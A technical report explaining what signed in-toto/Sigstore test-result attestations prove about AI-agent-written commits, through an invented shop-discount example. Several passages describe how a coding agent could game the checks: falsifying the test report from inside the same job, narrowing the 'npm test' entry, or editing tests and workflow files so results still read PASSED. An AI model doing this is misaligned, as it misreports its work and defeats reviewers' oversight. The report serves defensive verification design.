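# What a signed test-result attestation binds and what it leaves unproven

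## What a signed test-result attestation is

A signed test-result attestation is a machine-readable record that an automated testing system produces and signs. It identifies one exact version of a program, lists the tests that ran on it and gives the outcome. Anyone who receives the record can check which system issued it and whether anybody has altered it since, without having watched the run. It is one kind of software attestation. SLSA's *Software attestations*, a page of the security framework Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, defines that term as an authenticated statement about one or more software artifacts, which can be files, container images or versions of source code.

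Attestations come from supply-chain security, the field concerned with whether the program people install is the one its makers built. They are now also used to review code written by AI agents. In *Agentic process evidence* (2026), Kainan and Hershman of the software company JFrog cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers then approve it. They caution that such figures measure different things and do not amount to an industry consensus. Still, many reviewers now have to accept or refuse code that no person wrote, and a signed test result is one of the few pieces of evidence they have. They would like to conclude from a valid signature and a passing result that the change does what was asked.

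### From a request to a green result

The following invented example, used throughout this report, shows how a change reaches the reviewer. An online shop gives a 10% discount on larger orders. Its owner asks a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run commands, to lower the discount threshold from €200 to €100 of goods, excluding shipping. The agent finds the code that calculates the discount and edits it to test `total > 100`, but `total` includes shipping.

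The agent then records its work as a commit. In Git, which most software projects use to keep track of versions, a commit is a snapshot of all the project's files together with an author's name, a message and a pointer to the previous commit. Git computes a digest from all of this, a short string of letters and digits that looks random. The same content always gives the same digest, and changing a single character gives a different one, so the digest also serves as the commit's name. Two people with the same digest can be confident that they are talking about the same code, but the digest doesn't show who wrote the code or whether it is any good.

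Next the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the commit into the project's main version. This triggers the project's continuous integration (CI) platform. CI is the practice of merging small changes often and testing each one automatically. The platform reads a workflow, a file in the project that lists the steps to run, and starts a runner, the machine or container that fetches the commit and runs those steps. One step runs the tests. A test is a short piece of code that calls part of the program with a chosen input and compares the result with what the test's author expected. If every result matches, the platform shows a green mark beside the pull request. In the shop's case, all 214 tests pass.

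The reviewer now sees the edited lines, the green mark, and perhaps a description the agent wrote. The project may also protect its main version, so that the platform refuses the merge until a reviewer has approved it or a required check has passed. Kainan and Hershman point out that these controls were designed for human authors, whom a colleague could later ask what they did and why. Nobody can question an agent after its session ends, so the reviewer has to rely more on records.

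Someone who sees a green mark on the CI platform's web page trusts the platform to display the right result. An auditor a year later, or a program that decides at midnight whether to release the new version, may have only a copy. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) argues that a package registry's protections do not automatically follow a package once someone copies it to a mirror or carries it into an isolated network. A bare digest is not enough either, because it can confirm the content but not the origin. The same argument applies to test results, so the shop's workflow writes the result into an attestation and signs it, and the attestation passes verification.

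*Artifact attestations*, GitHub's documentation for its signing feature, recommends signing software that a project releases and advises against signing frequent builds made only for automated testing. A project that signs a test result for each pull request has decided that someone will later check these records. The same page warns that attestations provide no security benefit unless they are verified.

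### Envelope, statement and predicate

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer computes the signature from the message with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature fits the message, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that does. Kalu and Davis describe the result as a binding between an identity and a piece of content. It combines integrity, meaning the content has not changed, with authenticity, meaning it came from the claimed source.

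An attestation includes the signature's meaning in the signed text. A signature made directly on the shop's commit has no stated meaning. It might indicate who wrote the commit, that a reviewer approved it, or that it passed its tests. According to SLSA, such a raw signature conveys a single bit of information, whose meaning the signer and the verifier have to agree on separately, and each further bit needs another set of keys. The in-toto project, which works on verifiable records of how people make software, has specified a common format for attestations, with three layers.

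The outermost layer is the envelope. It holds the message, a label for the message's type and one or more signatures. The format that SLSA recommends has the name DSSE, and Sigstore's *package dsse*, part of an open-source project for signing software, gives the exact string that the signer signs:

`"DSSEv1" + SP + LEN(type) + SP + type + SP + LEN(payload) + SP + payload`

Here `SP` is a space, `LEN` is a length, `type` is the label and `payload` is the message. For an in-toto statement of 900 bytes, the string begins `DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 900`, and the statement follows. If the signature covered only the message, an attacker might take bytes signed as one kind of document and present them as another. Because the signed string includes the label, that substitution makes the signature invalid.

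The envelope contains the statement, which ties the claim to a particular thing. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* requires the statement to have a subject and a predicate type. The subject is whatever the attestation is about, which in the shop's attestation is the agent's commit. Each subject must have at least one digest. It may also have a name, but under the specification verifiers match subjects only by digest, so a familiar name doesn't show that the attestation concerns the code at hand. Two sets of digests match if any one of their entries agrees, and don't match if they have no algorithm in common.

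The predicate is the innermost layer and contains the claim itself. Its structure depends on the predicate type, an identifier that the verifier's software uses to interpret the predicate. In a 2023 guest post for SLSA, in-toto maintainers followed one commit through an imaginary project and attached several statements to it. One had a predicate for human review, with the result "PASSED" and a link to the review. Another had a predicate for test results, with the result "PASSED", the test configuration and the names of the tests. A further statement, about the build, had the finished program as its subject, identified by its own digest, and listed the commit among the materials that went into it. Someone with only the finished program would need the build statement to identify the commit and the test statement to find that commit's result.

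The shop's attestation is a signed statement from the test workflow of the shop's repository that the tests passed for the commit with a given digest. The signature and its certificate identify the workflow, the subject identifies the commit by its digest, and the predicate gives the test result.

### Checking an attestation

A program usually verifies an attestation through a series of comparisons. In SLSA's *Build*, a page on verifying software build attestations, the verifier checks the signature against keys it already trusts, then the subject, then the predicate type, and finally compares the contents with what it expects. The same order suits a test result. With the certificates that CI systems now commonly use, the signature step also includes checking the certificate behind the signature and the identity in that certificate.

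The verifier first rebuilds the signed string from the envelope and checks the signature against a public key. If anyone has changed "failed" to "passed" since the signing, or swapped the commit's digest for another, the check fails. If it succeeds, whoever held the matching private key signed exactly these bytes, but the verifier does not yet know who that was.

PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, from the public index of Python packages, explains the procedure that Sigstore calls "keyless" signing. The CI platform issues the running workflow a token, a short digital proof of which workflow it is. The workflow creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to a certificate authority called Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that binds the public key to the identity in the token. The workflow signs with the private key, which it can then discard.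 Websites rely on a similar arrangement, in which an authority vouches that a key belongs to a domain. Keyless signing therefore requires a trusted third party. To limit that trust, Sigstore records certificates and signatures in public logs, where the owner of an identity can look for signatures they never made. GitHub runs a separate Sigstore instance for private repositories, and that instance keeps no public log.

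To check the certificate, the verifier follows it back to a root certificate that it obtained beforehand by another route. The certificate is valid only briefly and will have expired long before most people look at it, so the verifier also needs evidence that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. This evidence is a signed timestamp from a timestamping service or an entry in a log. Sigstore's *Spec* for signing and verification software has the verifier establish the signing time first, because the certificate check depends on it.

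Even a valid certificate gives the verifier only a name, and anyone can obtain a certificate in their own name, so the verifier must compare that name with the signer it expected. In hosted CI, the signer is typically a workflow in a repository rather than a person. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* says that the user needs to know the signer's identity in advance, and advises projects to publish it somewhere that only trusted people can edit. A reviewer who takes the expected name from the attestation itself has not verified the signer, because the two names will always match. GitHub's *gh-attestation-verify*, the manual for its verification command, requires the user to give at least an owner or a repository and recommends giving the workflow's path as well. A check that specifies only the owner will accept an attestation from any workflow in any of that owner's repositories,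 including experimental ones.

The verifier then compares the subject's digest with the digest of the commit under review. This check is easy to forget because the signature verifies even if the attestation is about another commit. According to the documentation for Sigstore's Go library, verifying the signed bundle is not enough, and the caller must also supply the artifact and the identity. To skip either check, a programmer has to select an option with "Unsafe" in its name.

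The verifier checks the predicate type last. The shop's repository may hold several genuine attestations about the same commit from the same signer, and the verifier should not mistake a record of how a program was built for a record of its tests. GitHub's command accepts only build records by default, so a reviewer who wants a test result has to specify that type. Once the type is confirmed, the verifier can read the predicate and find the word "passed".

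### What a valid signature means

If all these comparisons succeed, a known signer issued exactly these bytes, and the bytes concern this commit, but the statement may still be false. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature shows that the signer authenticated with a given identity at a given time, assuming nobody has compromised Sigstore itself. It does not show that the signer should have signed the message or that the software is "good". PyPI similarly states that a valid signature on a package proves that someone had access to an identity while the package was being built, but the user must still decide whether to trust that identity.

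Kainan and Hershman add that a valid signature shows neither that the claims in the signed text are true nor that the text includes every relevant fact. A workflow might report "passed" after a run in which a test failed, or accurately report 214 passing tests but omit that it skipped others. The signature would verify in both cases. It fixes who issued the statement and what it says, but someone still has to check the statement against the test run.

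There is little dispute about this. The organisations that say it build or promote signing tools, and they would gain from claiming more. Kainan and Hershman propose a new kind of attestation, and their paper does not report the system in operation. The point about signatures does not depend on their design working, because a signature is a computation over bytes, and its outcome is the same whether the statement in those bytes is true or false.

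The signature is still useful. Without it, the reviewer of the shop's change could not rule out that the agent had typed the test result into a file by hand, or that somebody had copied a passing result from last month's commit. The signature also makes a false statement traceable, since the reviewer knows which workflow issued it and can inspect that workflow. The reviewer still has to work out what an authentic statement about tests shows about the discount.

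### The six premises

The reviewer's inference has more steps than its short form suggests. Written out, it rests on these premises:

1. The expected signer issued this statement.
2. The statement is about the change under review.
3. The stated tests ran as stated, with the stated result.
4. The tests still check what the reviewer believes they check.
5. The tests would fail if the code had a relevant fault.
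6. The tests check the requested behaviour.

The six premises support the conclusion that the change does what was asked only if all of them are true. The checks on the signature, the certificate and the signer's identity address premise 1, and the comparison of digests addresses premise 2. Verification shows that the signer asserted premise 3, which is a reason to believe it to the extent that the signer's workflow is reliable. No verification step checks premises 4 to 6, which concern the tests, because a signature covers a test report in the same way whether the tests are demanding or trivial.

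The last three premises can fail separately. An agent that edits the program can usually edit the tests in the same commit, so a test may keep its name while what it checks has changed. An unchanged test may be too weak to catch a mistake. And a set of tests may fail after almost any damage to the code, yet enforce a different rule from the one in the request, for example when the same misunderstanding shapes both the code and the tests.

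A change can be correct even if the argument for it has a gap, since correct code can come with poor tests or a badly made attestation. A reviewer can also read the code to establish what it does. But to the extent that the reviewer relies on the passing test result, confidence that all six premises hold cannot exceed confidence in the weakest of them, and it will usually be lower. For illustration, if each premise has a 95% chance of being true and the premises are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. They are probably not independent, since a careless project is likely to be careless in several places. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. Stronger cryptography can make the first two premises more likely to hold and, with a well-designed workflow, help with the third.

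## How the commit, command, environment and runner are bound

A report that 214 tests passed means little unless the reader also knows which version of the code was tested, which command ran the tests, what software was installed and what machine they ran on. For the shop, these are the agent's commit, `npm test`, a Linux container with the JavaScript runtime Node.js, and a virtual machine that GitHub supplied for the job.

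An attestation can record such a fact by content or by name. A digest identifies specific content and no longer matches if that content changes. A name such as `main` or `ubuntu-latest` only points to content, and whoever controls the name can point it to something else. This distinction matters for the first two premises of the reviewer's inference because the certificate identifies the signing workflow partly by name, and because a pull request can involve more than one commit digest. It matters even more to someone who wants to repeat the run next year and get the same result.

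### The fields of the test-result predicate

in-toto keeps a catalogue of predicate types that its maintainers have vetted for common uses. The type for tests is test-result, at version 0.1. The definition of it that in-toto provides for the Go programming language has six fields: `result`, `configuration`, `url`, `passedTests`, `warnedTests` and `failedTests`. autogov's *predicate* (2026), the documentation of an open-source tool that generates attestations in GitHub workflows, comments on each field and so shows how one producer fills them.

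The `result` field gives the overall outcome, which autogov records as PASSED, WARNED or FAILED. A program that decides whether to release a new version may read only this field.

The `configuration` field refers to the test run's configuration. The specification requires the field, according to autogov, but its list may be empty. Each entry is a resource descriptor, in-toto's general-purpose record for pointing at a file or another resource, and needs only one of an address, a digest or the content itself. According to the release notes in in-toto's *in toto attestation*, a descriptor can describe a mutable or an immutable resource. An entry with only an address is therefore valid even if somebody later replaces the file at that address. autogov's options for generating a test result include an address for the configuration but no digest.

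The optional `url` field links to the test run, for example to its logs. The signature covers the URL but not the page's contents, so a verifier can't use it to detect changes to the logs or recover logs the platform has deleted.

The other three fields list test names by outcome. autogov takes the names from a report in JUnit XML, a format that test tools in many languages can write. The predicate has no list for skipped tests, so autogov puts them under `warnedTests`, where a reviewer might mistake them for tests that ran and produced warnings. The predicate also has no field for the number of tests the project expected, so it doesn't show when the test tool failed to find a test file. By contrast, autogov's own format for code-scan results has a total count and a flag for an incomplete list.

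The shop's statement looks like this before signing. Angle brackets stand in for web addresses, and the digest and the list of tests are shortened.

```json
{
  "_type": "<in-toto Statement, version 1>",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "shop",
      "digest": { "gitCommit": "4c1e9a70..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "<in-toto test-result, version 0.1>",
  "predicate": {
    "result": "PASSED",
    "configuration": [
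      { "name": "package.json",
        "uri": "<address of package.json on main>" }
    ],
    "url": "<address of the test run>",
    "passedTests": [
      "discount applies to a large order",
      "..."
    ],
    "warnedTests": [],
    "failedTests": []
  }
}
```

The label `gitCommit`, one of several that in-toto has added for Git, marks the digest as a Git commit ID. The `configuration` entry is valid but weak because it points to `package.json`, the file that describes a JavaScript project, on the main branch. A reader who follows the address later will find the version current at that time, and even on the day of the run, the main branch's version might have differed from the one in the agent's commit.

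The statement does not mention `npm test`, the version of Node.js or the container image, and the predicate has no dedicated field for a command or an environment. Other predicate types can record such facts. According to *attestation format*, documentation from the software-security company Xygeni, in-toto's type for vulnerability reports includes which scanner ran and how it was invoked.

A producer could add its own `command` field. The signature would cover it and a person could read it, but in-toto's parsing rules generally require consumers to ignore fields they don't recognise. Enforcing a policy such as "accept only runs of the full test suite" would then require a verifier written for that producer. The producer could also put the command in a `configuration` descriptor, since a descriptor may contain content and a command is short enough to include whole.

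Many producers put these facts in a second attestation. SLSA's provenance format, made for builds, has separate fields for external parameters, internal parameters, resolved dependencies and the builder. These fields could hold a test command and the digest of an image. autogov generates a metadata predicate with the runner's operating system and processor type, the workflow's path and inputs, the trigger, the run number and the commit, but it too has no field for the command. Gradle, which makes a build tool for Java and other languages, publishes a separate predicate about the build tool. Two attestations about the same commit may come from different runs, so a reviewer who combines them has to confirm that both certificates contain the same run address.

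Practice is still unsettled, so a reviewer can't assume that two projects fill the same six fields in the same way. Carabiner Systems' *beaker* runs a project's tests itself and then attests the result, so the command comes from the tool and not from whoever writes the predicate. Its makers call it experimental, and so far it can launch only Go tests. In *R&D Figure out how to include tests as part of attestations*, Demeester at Red Hat proposed relying on test-result attestations because rerunning the tests of every component his team downloads would not scale. His ticket, marked "unresolved", leaves open how to generate and validate them.

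### Certificate claims and job-written claims

The signature covers the whole statement and the certificate accompanies it, so a verification tool may display facts from both together, though they come from different sources. The certificate claims come from GitHub, which describes the run in the identity token it issues to the workflow. Fulcio copies those facts into the certificate. The job-written claims are the contents of the predicate, which a step of the job writes.

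GitHub's *actions/attest*, a ready-made signing step that a workflow can include, has three documented modes. If the workflow supplies only a subject, the action generates a build record itself. If the workflow supplies a list of the software's components, the action attests that list. For any other kind of claim, including a test result, the workflow supplies the predicate as a string or a file of up to 16 megabytes. The documentation calls this a "user-supplied predicate", and its example signs an empty one, `{}`. The action puts a valid signature on whatever JSON it receives and cannot compare that JSON with the test run.

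Other platforms use the same arrangement. JFrog's *Evidence Predicate* describes the predicate as a JSON file with user-defined contents and as the "source of truth" for automated systems and policy checks. An automated policy may therefore depend entirely on text that a step of the job wrote.

The commit and the kind of runner appear in both autogov's metadata predicate and the certificate. For the predicate, autogov reads them from environment variables, which are named values that a program receives from the process that started it. The certificate's values come directly from GitHub. If the two disagree, the reviewer should rely on the certificate, because a step of the job can start a program with any environment variables. Whether job-written claims can be believed in general depends on what else can happen inside the job, which the next section examines.

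The job also supplies the subject. GitHub's action accepts a path, a digest or a file of checksums, and if given none of these, it reads a list that earlier workflow steps have added to. Comparing the subject's digest with the commit under review therefore shows only that the workflow recorded the right commit. The reviewer has to check the commit in the certificate for independent support.

Hash formats also make it hard to use a commit as the subject with GitHub's action. The action takes SHA-256 digests for its subjects, or SHA-512 digests from a checksum file, while most Git repositories still name commits with the older SHA-1. A workflow that uses the action can attest a file, such as a source archive, and rely on the certificate to identify the commit. The shop wanted the commit itself as the subject, so its workflow builds the statement and signs it with another Sigstore client. Fulcio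 issues the certificate in both cases.

Sigstore publishes a list of the fields that Fulcio can write into a certificate, with the claim behind each field on several CI platforms. On GitHub, they cover the four facts unevenly:

- The commit has a field of its own, Source Repository Digest. Further fields give the repository's address and the branch or other reference.
- The command has none. Two fields, Build Config Digest and Build Signer Digest, fix the version of the workflow files, and a reader can look up the command there.
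- The software environment has none either. A field with the confusing name Runner Environment records who hosts the machine and nothing about what is installed on it.
- The runner has that hosting field, plus Run Invocation URI, the address of the particular run and attempt.

A Build Trigger field also records the event that started the run, such as a push or a pull request.

These fields also make premise 1, that the expected signer issued the statement, more precise. Sigstore's list separates addresses, whose meaning may change, from fixed identifiers and digests. If a repository's owner gives up an account name and somebody else registers it, the address could lead to a stranger's repository, but the numeric repository identifier in the certificate would differ. A workflow's address can change meaning too. Sigstore's example of a signer's address ends in `@v1.4.0`, a version tag that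 a maintainer can usually move to another commit, while the digest in the neighbouring field stays the same. A reviewer who checks only the readable address therefore relies on weaker evidence, although the difference may be small for a repository that the reviewer's own organisation controls.

On other platforms the certificate can contain less. Sigstore requires a platform to identify its token issuer, the build instructions responsible for the signing and the kind of hosting. It only recommends the commit digest, and the trigger and run address are optional. Sigstore's own mapping lists no commit digest claim for the CI service Codefresh. For Buildkite, another CI service, it lists no claim for the repository's address or even for the required build instructions. A participant in a GitHub code review explained that the repository address is missing because Buildkite has no access to the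 source repository, and its runner works out the address and branch during the job. These facts are therefore job-written on such a platform, and a reviewer can't assume they are as trustworthy as they are on GitHub.

### The commit

A commit digest is the strongest of these bindings because it covers every file in the commit, including tests, settings and workflow files. For pull requests, though, it is easy to get the wrong digest. When a pull request triggers a workflow in the ordinary way, GitHub by default creates a temporary merge commit that combines the newest commit on the proposed branch (the branch head) with the current main version, and runs the workflow on that. The merge commit and the branch head have different digests, and they may have different files if someone has changed the main version since the agent started work. Sigstore describes the certificate's digest only as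 the commit that the run "was based upon", so for an ordinary pull-request run it is the digest of the temporary merge commit.

The shop's workflow sets the checkout step to fetch the branch head. With the default settings, the runner would test the merge commit, while the workflow recorded the agent's commit as the statement's subject. Every check from the previous section would still succeed, but the attested result would belong to a different set of files from the agent's commit. Even with the branch head checked out, the certificate contains the merge commit's digest, so the two digests in the shop's attestation differ, and the reviewer needs to know why. A merge commit includes its parents' digests, so anyone who can still fetch it can confirm that one parent is `4c1e9a70...`. However, GitHub makes a new temporary merge commit when either branch changes, and the old one may become hard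 to obtain.

Either commit is a reasonable choice, but the reviewer has to know which one ran. A run on the branch head shows how the agent's commit behaves alone, while a run on the merge commit is closer to what the shop will have after accepting the change and can reveal conflicts with a colleague's recent work. The certificate's reference field usually ends in `/merge` for a pull-request run, but it doesn't show what the checkout step actually fetched. The trigger field also matters because GitHub's `pull_request_target` event responds to pull requests too, but runs the workflow from the main version. The certificate then records a commit the agent had no part in.

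The digest changes again after the merge because the final merge commit has its own time and message, even if its files are the same as those in the temporary one. A tree digest solves this because a Git tree records only the files and folders in a commit, not its author, message or history. The in-toto list of digest types includes `gitTree`. If the tested tree and the merged tree have the same digest, the tests ran on exactly the files that entered the main version. If somebody changed the main version in between, the digests will normally differ and the project should test again.

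A correct commit digest identifies the files as Git stored them, but the tests run on a working copy, which may differ. An earlier step in the workflow may generate code, convert files or apply a patch. These changes don't alter the commit, so its digest stays valid. Just before the tests, the workflow can use Git to compare the tracked files with the commit and stop if any differ. Untracked files need a separate check.

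### The command

The command `npm test` makes `npm`, the standard JavaScript package manager, run whatever the "test" entry in `package.json` contains. In the shop's project, that entry is `jest`, a program that finds and runs all of a project's tests. If the agent changed the entry to `jest test/cart`, `npm test` would run only the test files with `test/cart` in their path. The workflow file and the command in the log's heading would stay the same, and an attestation that recorded "command: npm test" would be true both before and after the change.

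Most test commands have this layered structure. A GitHub workflow from a project written in Go runs `go test ./...`, which tests every package below the current folder, so the set of tests depends on which folders exist. According to a comment beside the command, the project can't run its tests with Go's race detector, which looks for faults in programs that do several things at once, because the tests themselves alter shared settings. A reader who sees only "PASSED" wouldn't know that the race detector was off, which limits the faults the run could find.

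Tools can also lose the command by recording something else in its place. Tekton, a CI system that runs on the container platform Kubernetes, produces build records with a field for the entrypoint, the command that starts a step. Its documentation, *In-toto attestation formatter*, acknowledges as a limitation that the formatter fills this field with the task's name, because capturing the real entrypoint would take more work. Anyone who reads the field without the documentation could easily mistake the name for the command.

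The commit digest covers both the `package.json` that defined "test" and Jest's configuration file, since both are in the commit. But the agent made the commit, so the digest fixes the agent's version of those files, whatever they contain. To find out whether they have changed, the reviewer has to compare them with an approved version, and the pull request's list of changed files is a good place to start. A later section covers edits to the tests themselves.

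The workflow file has the same weakness because, in an ordinary pull-request run, GitHub takes it from the merge commit. An agent with permission to edit workflow files can therefore change the step that runs the tests or the step that writes the predicate. The certificate records the workflow's version in Build Config Digest, but that value is the digest of a whole commit. It changes with every commit, even when the workflow file doesn't, so a verifier can't simply compare it with a stored value.

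A reusable workflow, which other workflows can call, gives a stronger binding. A project can keep it in a separate repository where the agent can't write. GitHub recommends that organisations run their builds through known and vetted reusable workflows, and says that these can isolate a build from the workflow that called it. The certificate identifies the called workflow as the signer, by address and digest. The digest belongs to the separate repository, so it stays the same until the shop deliberately adopts a new version, and a verifier can require it. If the agent redirected the shop's workflow to a different reusable workflow, the signer in the certificate would change and verification would fail.

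The vetted workflow can also start Jest directly instead of running `npm test`, using a configuration file from its own repository. This fixes which program runs and which folders it searches, but the agent's commit still supplies the tests and so determines what they check. The calling workflow may also pass in settings, and the certificate has no field for them. A vetted workflow should therefore accept few settings, and none that select tests.

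### The environment

The environment is everything besides the shop's own code that can affect a test: the operating system, the version of Node.js, the packages the shop relies on, environment variables, services the tests contact over the network, and the date. The commit contains only some of the files that define the environment, and the certificate has no field for it.

A container image supplies the operating system and Node.js. The shop's workflow specifies the image as `node:22`, where `22` is a tag. The image's publishers move the tag whenever they release an update, so two runs of the same workflow may use different images. GitHub's documentation for the signing action tells users to omit the tag from the name of an image they attest, because the digest identifies the specific image. The same reasoning applies to an image used for testing. If the workflow specifies the image by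 digest, each run either gets the same files or fails with an error.

The record also needs to identify the exact packages used. A project's `package.json` usually gives a version range for each package. For example, `^4.2.0` accepts version 4.2.0 and any later release below 5. If the shop recorded only ranges, two runs on the same commit a week apart could test against different package versions. A lock file lists the exact version of every package, including packages that other packages need, with a digest for each download. The command `npm ci` installs exactly what the lock file lists and stops if the lock file conflicts with `package.json`. The lock file is part of the commit, so the commit digest covers it. But the agent can edit the lock file, and some packages run installation scripts that may download files the lock file doesn't cover.

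The Go project's workflow fixes the content of some inputs and identifies others only by name. It specifies each ready-made action by a full commit digest, with the readable version in a comment, and reads the Go version from a file in the repository. It also turns on a cache, which reuses files from earlier runs, and requests the machine as `ubuntu-latest`.

A digest can't pin network services or the clock, because they have no content until the test requests it. Suppose one of the shop's tests orders €95 of goods, fetches the shipping price from the carrier's live service and expects no discount. The agent's code compares the total, including shipping, with €100. If shipping costs €4.90, the total is €99.90 and the test passes. If the carrier raises the price to €5.90, the total is €100.90, the code grants the discount and the test fails, even though the commit, command, image and packages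 are the same. The clock can also change the result. A test that uses a voucher valid until 31 December will start failing at New Year with no change to the code.

The usual remedy is to replace the live service with recorded answers and give the tests a fixed date, both of which are then stored in the commit. Some projects also make the test run hermetic, which means cutting it off from the network so that only declared inputs can reach it. Tekton lists metadata about this property among the things its formatter does not yet fill in, so the attestation may not record that a run was hermetic. Results can still vary in a hermetic run, because tests may use random numbers or depend on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first, and a container shares the host machine's kernel.

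With the fields that test-result already has, the shop could record much more than it did. This list could replace the single address in `configuration`:

```json
"configuration": [
  { "name": "package.json",
    "digest": { "sha256": "b81d..." } },
  { "name": "package-lock.json",
    "digest": { "sha256": "07fa..." } },
  { "name": "container image",
    "digest": { "sha256": "e3c9..." } },
  { "name": "test command",
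    "content": "bnBtIHRlc3Q=" }
]
```

The last value is `npm test` in Base64, an encoding that represents any data as plain characters. The image digest is the most useful addition, because the image is not part of the commit. The digests of the two package files let a reader detect whether an earlier step changed those files before the tests ran. The job writes all four entries itself, so they make the statement more precise but not more trustworthy. An image digest inside a vetted reusable workflow has better support, because the certificate identifies the workflow's exact version and anyone can look up which image that version specifies.

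### The runner

The certificate's Runner Environment field records whether the runner was a machine in the platform's own cloud or one that the customer runs, but the certificate doesn't identify the particular machine. On GitHub, the field's two values are `github-hosted` and `self-hosted`.

GitHub starts a fresh virtual machine for each job on its standard hosted runners and discards it afterwards. A company's self-hosted runner may be a computer that has been in use for a year, with files from earlier jobs still on the disk. If the agent ran code on it yesterday, that code could have left something behind that affects today's tests. Some organisations reset their own machines after each job, but the certificate doesn't show whether a machine was reset. A verifier can use an option in GitHub's verification command to refuse all self-hosted runners, but this excludes projects that need special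 hardware.

Even for hosted machines, the field identifies only a class of machine. A workflow chooses its machine with a label such as `ubuntu-latest`, which GitHub periodically moves to a newer Ubuntu release. A label such as `ubuntu-24.04` fixes the release, but GitHub still updates the software installed on those machines. The certificate contains neither the label nor the disk image's version. The run's log typically shows the version, for as long as the platform keeps it. Running the tests in a container chosen by digest makes them depend less on the machine, though the machine's processor and kernel still matter.

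The run address is the certificate's most specific detail about the execution. On GitHub it includes a run number and an attempt number, so an address ending in `/attempts/3` belongs to the third attempt. The predicate has no field for earlier attempts. The reviewer of the shop's change would want to know about them, since a test that passes only sometimes may point to a fault in the code or in the test.

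A fresh machine is clean only when the job starts. Before the step that writes the predicate, the job downloads packages, runs their installation scripts and executes the agent's code. The certificate would look the same whether or not any of this interfered with the result. It helps to run the tests in one job and pass the report to a second job, on a new machine, that does the signing. The second job never executes the agent's code, but it still has to rely on the report it receives.

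The table applies to a project on GitHub. The first row covers the signer, and the others cover the commit, command, environment and runner.

| Fact | Who vouches for it | What is fixed | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing workflow | GitHub, through the certificate | The repository's numeric identifier and the digest of the workflow's version | The meaning of a readable address or version tag; the settings a calling workflow passes in |
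| Commit | GitHub for the commit the run was based on; the job for the subject | Every file in the commit that has the digest | Whether the job tested the branch head or a merge commit; changes to the working copy before the tests |
| Command | The job, if it records the command at all; GitHub for the version of the workflow | The text of the command in that version | What `npm test` means in the agent's `package.json`; which tests the configuration selects |
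| Environment | The job, if it records the environment at all | The image, if the workflow uses a digest; packages, if it installs from the lock file | Images behind tags, packages within ranges, network services, the clock, random numbers |
| Runner | GitHub, through the certificate | Hosted or self-hosted; the address of the run and attempt | The machine's software version; leftovers on a self-hosted machine; anything earlier steps changed |

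## Whether the reported run happened as stated

GitHub vouches for the certificate in the shop's attestation, but a step of the job wrote the word "PASSED". Premise 3, that the stated tests ran as stated with the stated result, depends on the information that step used. It may have used a false report, or a true report of one passing run that followed several failed runs of the same code.

### Who wrote "PASSED"

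Jest loads the agent's code and the tests into one process and writes the outcomes to a report file. A script turns the report into the predicate for signing.

All of this happens in one job on one machine. The agent's code runs with the same permissions as Jest, so it can change whatever Jest can change, including the report. If it falsified the report, the signature would still be genuine. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited ten AI agent benchmarks and found evaluators that trusted results produced in the same environment as the code under test.

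Ordinary mistakes can also produce a false result. A program returns an exit code when it finishes, and CI platforms treat zero as success and any other number as failure. If the shop's workflow sends the output of `npm test` to a second program that saves it to a file, the step may return only the second program's exit code, and so succeed even though tests failed.

Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam (2025), in *On the Illusion of Success*, call a job a silent failure when the platform marks it as successful although it did not finish its work. They analysed 142,387 jobs from 81 projects at the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS. Developers had rerun about 11% of the successful jobs without changing the code, and about 35% of those reruns came more than a day later. These reruns are only an indirect sign of silent failures, since people may rerun a successful job for other reasons.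 Aïdasso and colleagues also read 92 public reports of silent failures. Errors in saving or passing on files accounted for 28% of them, caching errors for 23% and ignored exit codes for 18%. Engineers at TELUS mentioned test jobs that skipped faulty files because of caching.

A check can even pass because it never ran. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate, an automated check that can block a release, which passed in 48 seconds because much of its work had failed to start. Nobody had initialised one of the databases it needed. One part of the gate ran neither of its two checks, and another ran six of its eight. The gate counted failures only among checks that had produced a result, so when there were no results, it counted zero failures and treated that as a pass. The problem lasted about two weeks.

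Jeon's repair compares the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run, and adds a third outcome, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The next build turned red. Outsiders can't inspect the system because Jeon anonymised it, but the logic is easy to confirm because any rule that only counts failures will pass an empty set of checks.

The shop's script could make the same mistake by writing "PASSED" whenever the report lists no failures, even if some test files failed to load. Although the predicate lacks an expected total, a verifier can compare the names under `passedTests` with those from the last approved run on the main version. If that run had 214 tests and this one has 190, the verifier can refuse the result until someone explains the difference. This comparison can't catch a test that the report wrongly lists as passed.

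### Separating the result from the tested code

Users of a build platform could similarly try to falsify the record of a build. SLSA distinguishes the platform's control plane, which starts each build and produces its record, from the tenant, the untrusted user who defines the build's steps. For the shop, GitHub operates the control plane, while the workflow's steps and the agent's code belong to the tenant.

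Two requirements at Build Level 3, the highest level in SLSA's current build track, concern this separation:

- "Unforgeable" requires the platform to keep the signing key away from the environment that runs the tenant's steps. The control plane must also generate or verify every field of the record, with a few exceptions such as the digest of the finished file.
- "Isolated" requires the platform to prevent a build from reaching the platform's secrets, influencing another build that runs at the same time, leaving changes behind for a later build, or putting false entries in a shared cache.

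Level 2 already requires some protection against tampering by tenants, but sets no minimum strength for that protection. GitHub says its attestations provide Level 2 by themselves and can reach Level 3 with a reusable workflow.

Both requirements are about build provenance, the record of how a platform produced a file, and meeting them doesn't by itself make test results trustworthy. The control plane's own records show which commit and workflow it started, but finding out whether the program calculates the right price for a €110 order requires running it and checking the answer. SLSA also places no requirements on the build itself and limits Level 3 to ensuring that "a well-intentioned build runs securely".

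A project can apply the same idea to its tests by signing the report in a separate job and giving only that job permission to request an identity token. The agent's code then can't obtain a certificate in the workflow's name. This protects the signature but not the contents of the report.

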